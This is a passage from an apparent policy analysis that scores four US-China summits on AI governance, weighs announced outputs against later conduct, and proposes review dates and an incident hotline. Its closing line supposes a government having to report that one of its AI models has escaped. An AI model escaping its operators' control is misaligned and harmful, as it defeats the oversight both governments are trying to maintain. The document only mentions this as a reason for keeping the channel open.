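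The deadline for a change in domestic practice is September 2027, but the early signs from the White House are poor. On 24 September Trump wrote, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the US Department of Justice), according to Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026). The dialogue has not yet faced a crisis. Washington's tighter chip controls in November did not stop the presidents from meeting, but such controls are part of the ordinary rivalry and test the dialogue less than an arms sale to Taiwan would.

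**Shenzhen.** The presidents did not create a second channel, so this meeting scores the same as Washington on every test that depends on one. They may not have discussed it, since Xinhua's report doesn't mention it. Trump said that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" on AI, but "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). An undefined promise can't change domestic rules, and at the same summit Trump said of strong regulation that "I won't allow that". No list of technical staff is public, and the deadlines for another session and for a change in domestic practice have not yet passed.

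### Costs of the four meetings

Outsiders cannot confirm that any of these meetings caused any of the four harms, but they rarely could even if one had. A government that discovered a leak would probably keep quiet about it, and allies seldom complain in public about a missed briefing.

There is no sign of a concession on chips. After Shenzhen, Bessent told reporters that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence, according to AsiaOne. A trade of AI promises for tariff cuts would be much harder to spot than a chip concession. The September round that included AI also covered tariff cuts and an extension of the trade truce, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

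Sources disagree about whether Trump spoke of leaving AI "exactly where it is" before or after his talks with Xi. The remark may suggest that the talks delayed defences, but only if it came after them. Prescott dates it after the meetings, while an Associated Press story carried by Naharnet dates it to early on 24 September, before the summit talks. If the Associated Press is right, the talks cannot have caused Trump's attitude, although he did use China's supposed agreement to defend it.

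### How the weights change the verdict

To compare outputs with conduct, we can score each meeting's outputs out of three, with one mark for a text on AI that both governments confirm, one for an agreed date for more AI talks, and one for a specific new promise that both acknowledge. Geneva scores zero, and Lima scores two because it set no date. Washington scores three because the presidents agreed on a forum, a November exchange and an incident channel, as The Korea Times also reported. Shenzhen scores zero because only American officials have described an AI agreement there.

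The table shows these marks as a score out of 100. The lower number is the score if every unknown or undecided indicator counts as a fail, and the higher number is the score if they all count as passes.

| Meeting | Outputs count for 75%, conduct for 25% | Outputs count for 25%, conduct for 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva | 0–6 | 0–19 |
| Lima | 50–63 | 17–54 |
| Washington | 75–97 | 25–91 |
| Shenzhen | 0–22 | 0–66 |

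For Washington, the three outputs together are worth 75 points under the first weighting. If 50 is the pass mark, the meeting succeeded on the day of the announcement, and nothing either government did afterwards could change that result. Under the second weighting, the outputs are worth 25 points together, and each of the eight indicators adds about 9.4 if passed. Washington needs to pass three indicators to reach 50, and so far no one can confirm that it has passed any.

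The second weighting is better for deciding whether to continue, because announcements are easy for governments to make. But there is hardly any conduct to judge in the first few weeks, so a reviewer could let outputs count for half at the start, a quarter after six months and nothing after a year. By that standard, the Lima statement would now count for nothing unless someone could show that it had influenced how either country commands its nuclear forces.

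### Other people's tests of success

Thorbecke proposes a modest goal, in which each side can see enough of what the other fears about AI and is doing about it that suspicion doesn't become an excuse for recklessness. Talks could achieve this without trust, but it is hard to decide how much visibility is enough. One way is to ask American officials, before and after a session, to predict how Chinese regulators would handle five hypothetical incidents, and to ask Chinese officials to predict the American response. If each side predicted two of the five answers correctly before the session and four after it, the talks would have improved visibility, even if both sides disliked what they learned.

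Thorbecke also wants the talks kept apart from the economic contest. On that point September's combined session failed.

A more demanding list comes from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. According to Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, someone involved in the Chinese side of the negotiations said that time had been very short in September, so the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November. The account suggests three:

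- a shared classification of AI risks, including what counts as a "major risk" or a serious loss of control
- rules on which incidents a government must report, how soon, with what information, and what happens if it doesn't
- a wider setting for AI governance, in which China takes full part and more countries have a voice.

The first two overlap with the indicator for triggers, but consequences for failing to report would go further than anything in the scorecard. American officials could test whether Beijing really wants such consequences by asking which ones it would accept for itself. The account isn't an official Chinese position, though, and Beijing's published statements contain no such demand.

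Abiri thinks the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system, because an incident channel becomes useful only after something has gone wrong. Such a requirement would count as a changed domestic practice on the scorecard. Trump's opposition to regulation makes this the least likely of the eight passes on the American side, but only one government needs to act for a pass, and China could extend its existing compulsory tests.

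Prescott warns that a worse incident would make the September summit a blunder. This warning usefully pushes governments to hurry, but it depends too much on luck to be a good measure of success. Two summits that achieved equally little would be judged differently if a model caused a disaster after only one of them.

### When to continue, change or stop

The first full review should be on 25 March 2027, six months after the Washington agreement. The governments should continue if they have held a session of officials, included model testers on both sides and passed one unannounced test of the channel. Those are the three passes Washington needs under the stricter weighting, and officials who want the talks to work can achieve all three.

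If the two sides are meeting but missing those marks, the remedy depends on which mark they missed. If a delegation has no testers, the two sides should set up a separate technical working group. If tariffs or chips keep taking up the time, they should hold the AI session in a different week from the trade talks. A slow answer on the channel may mean only that the duty officer needs permission to speak. Each change should be tried for six months before the next review.

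Washington or Beijing should stop holding the high-level sessions if there are still fewer than three passes on 25 September 2027 and it has already tried to fix the problem. Three unanswered channel tests in a row would justify stopping sooner, because they would probably mean that someone on the other side had decided not to answer. If innocent faults, such as a broken line, spoil one test in five and occur independently, the chance of three in a row is 0.2³, or 0.8%.

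Some problems call for an immediate pause. If a delegate reveals a method for building stronger models that they weren't cleared to share, technical exchanges should stop until investigators know what happened. If Beijing makes further AI talks conditional on an arms sale to Taiwan, or Washington makes them conditional on a trade concession, the other government should refuse the condition and leave the invitation to talk open.

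A suspension over an unrelated quarrel is different, because earlier dialogues suggest such a suspension is likely sooner or later. The government that still wants to talk should keep its duty officers in place, send a test message every month and propose a new meeting date every three months. It should treat the sessions as over only after a year without a reply.

Both sides should keep the incident channel open even if they give up on the meetings. Staffing it with a few trained people costs little, and either government may still need to tell the other that one of its models has escaped.
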